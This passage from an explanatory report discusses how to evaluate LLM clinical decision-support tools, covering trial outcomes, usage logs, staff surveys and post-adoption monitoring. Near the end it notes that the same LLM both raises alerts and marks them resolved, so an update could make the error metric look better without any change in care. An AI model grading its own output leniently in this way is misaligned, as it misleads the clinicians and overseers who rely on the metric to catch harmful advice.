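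Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also put the total number for such rare events above 100,000. They decided not to extend their trial.

### Choosing what to measure

These numbers are the main reason most studies measure something other than patients' health. Each substitute measure has merits, but a system can improve it without helping patients.

**Changed decisions.** An answer is unlikely to help a patient unless it affects what the clinician does, and prescribing software already records much of what clinicians do. But a changed decision is not necessarily a better one. In the Nigerian study, health workers changed their prescribing plans for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. After the feedback, they ordered fewer malaria tests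 that turned out negative, but more negative tests for urinary tract infection and anemia, and they did not find a significantly larger share of the patients who had these conditions.

A count of changed decisions is therefore of little use unless someone judges whether the changes were improvements. Ideally, that person has examined the patient, as in Kano, although this means paying for two consultations.

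Clinicians are short of time, so a faster answer is a benefit, and a small trial can detect it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to a specialist.

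Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had first used the PreA chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not, a reduction of 29%. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the reports but still saved over a minute per patient. Patients spent an extra three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Those who had used it rated communication with the doctor 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who had not, though patients knew which group they were in.

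The trial clearly met its goals, but these concerned only time and people's opinions of the visit. The researchers found no detectable difference in the specialists' notes or decisions. This is reassuring for anyone worried that doctors will copy a chatbot's diagnosis, but it is not evidence that patients got better care. Time should be paired with another measure, because a wrong answer given in 20 seconds would count as a success on time alone.

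**Guideline adherence.** Software can check guideline adherence for every visit, and for some questions it is a better measure than patients' recovery. For example, withholding an unnecessary antibiotic helps slow resistance, a benefit that following that patient for 14 days won't detect. In the Kenyan trial, correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever did not differ significantly between the groups. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

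Clinicians can follow guidelines closely and still make other errors. Before Penda used LLMs, it built decision trees into its record system, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. Korom and colleagues reported that large gaps in history-taking and diagnosis remained.

For most hospitals, the best main outcome is probably a blinded specialist's grade of the clinician's decision, as in a study with written cases, with time as a secondary outcome. Admissions and return visits belong in the trial as a safety check, though finding no difference in them would not prove safety.

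### Quick Clinical's missing result

The trial of Quick Clinical, the Australian search system, had prescribing as a main outcome. Trip Database (2006), which runs a medical search engine, objected on its blog that the trial would not check patient outcomes. The researchers don't seem to have published results on prescribing. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Impact of an online evidence retrieval system on decision-making in general practice* (2005), lists the trial as completed, with the protocol as its only output.

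The researchers did publish data on usage in *Long-Term Patterns of Online Evidence Retrieval Use in General Practice* (Magrabi, Westbrook and colleagues, 2008). The study followed 59 general practitioners who had Quick Clinical from May 2005 to April 2006, the period of the planned trial. Another 81 had expressed interest but never completed the registration and tutorial. The paper describes the work as uncontrolled and includes no data on prescriptions.

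The doctors averaged about 10 searches a month on Quick Clinical in the first two months, 4.4 in the third, and between 0.4 and 2.6 after that. They each saw about 139 patients a week, so at the average rates in Del Fiol and colleagues' review, they would have looked into about 170 questions a month. After the third month, Quick Clinical can have handled fewer than 2% of these. Even if every search had led to a perfect answer, so few searches could hardly have changed asthma prescriptions by the 10% that Coiera and colleagues had hoped to detect.

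A four-week pilot in 2002 had looked much better, with 8.7 searches per doctor. In *General practitioners' use of online evidence during consultations*, 83% of the doctors thought the system could improve care, and one in four users reported that it had. Any pilot of a QA system should last at least six months, because use in the first two months may reflect little more than curiosity.

### What usage logs and staff surveys can show

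Logs are good evidence of whether and when people use a system, and whether they keep using it. The first version of AI Consult, in 2024, worked only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians chose the short summary for 61% of their requests, which is useful for designing answers. In interviews, they said they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. That is reasonable in most cases, but clinicians won't ask for help with mistakes they haven't noticed. Penda's next version ran automatically.

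Logs and user ratings don't show whether the advice was good. Clinicians rated 31% of the first version's responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were a thumbs-up. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the same version. About 99% of the responses fitted local guidelines, but 7.8% (115) contained a harmful recommendation, and clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of these. The reviewers found no patient harmed as a result.

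If harmful advice was equally common in the other responses, users flagged at most about one harmful response in 50. The comparison is rough because the physicians reviewed only the longest of the four kinds of response, but a thumbs-down button is clearly a poor way to detect harmful advice.

Staff surveys have similar limits, because staff can judge whether a tool is pleasant and quick but usually don't learn how their patients fared. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said it improved the quality of their care. In Nigeria, health workers overwhelmingly found the LLM's feedback helpful, while the physicians who examined the same patients saw little benefit.

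Surveys are more useful for finding out what people do with a tool and what worries them. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clinicians at the Mayo Clinic who had access to ChatGPT for two months. At the start, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using it for clinical reasoning, and five of 17 did at the end. Several still preferred tools that link to evidence, such as OpenEvidence, for questions with higher stakes. The shift could be due to chance, since there were few respondents and only 49% of those eligible answered the second survey. Still, a hospital that saw the same shift in its own staff should ask them why.

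### Monitoring after adoption

Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A QA system can also change when its vendor rewrites the prompt or adds documents to the collection, so a hospital has to keep testing the system after buying it.

The easiest check is to rerun a fixed set of questions from the hospital's own clinicians whenever the vendor changes anything. A pharmacist or doctor then needs to read only the answers whose advice has changed. This works only if the vendor announces its updates, which the hospital can require in the contract.

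Penda's record system also has a shadow mode, in which the software logs the LLM's responses without showing them to clinicians. Penda used this to see which alerts the control group would have received. A hospital could run a new version of an LLM the same way for a few weeks and compare its answers to real questions with the old version's.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers that clinicians received. If 5% of answers contain a harmful error, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% do, the sample has to be 300 for the same chance. The sample should be random because users report few of the errors.

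Clinics can use automatic measures between these reviews. Penda tracks the share of visits that end with a red alert still unresolved. During the rollout, this share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. Physicians' ratings partly support this measure. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, however, the color was unrelated to the error rate.

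The same LLM raises alerts and classifies them as resolved or unresolved, so an update that made its classifications more lenient would lower the share of red visits without any change in care. After each update, physicians need to rate a new sample of visits to check whether the colors still mean the same thing.

Monitoring has to include what reaches the clinician's screen. Early in Penda's rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen then. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it could not tell whether anyone had seen the advice.
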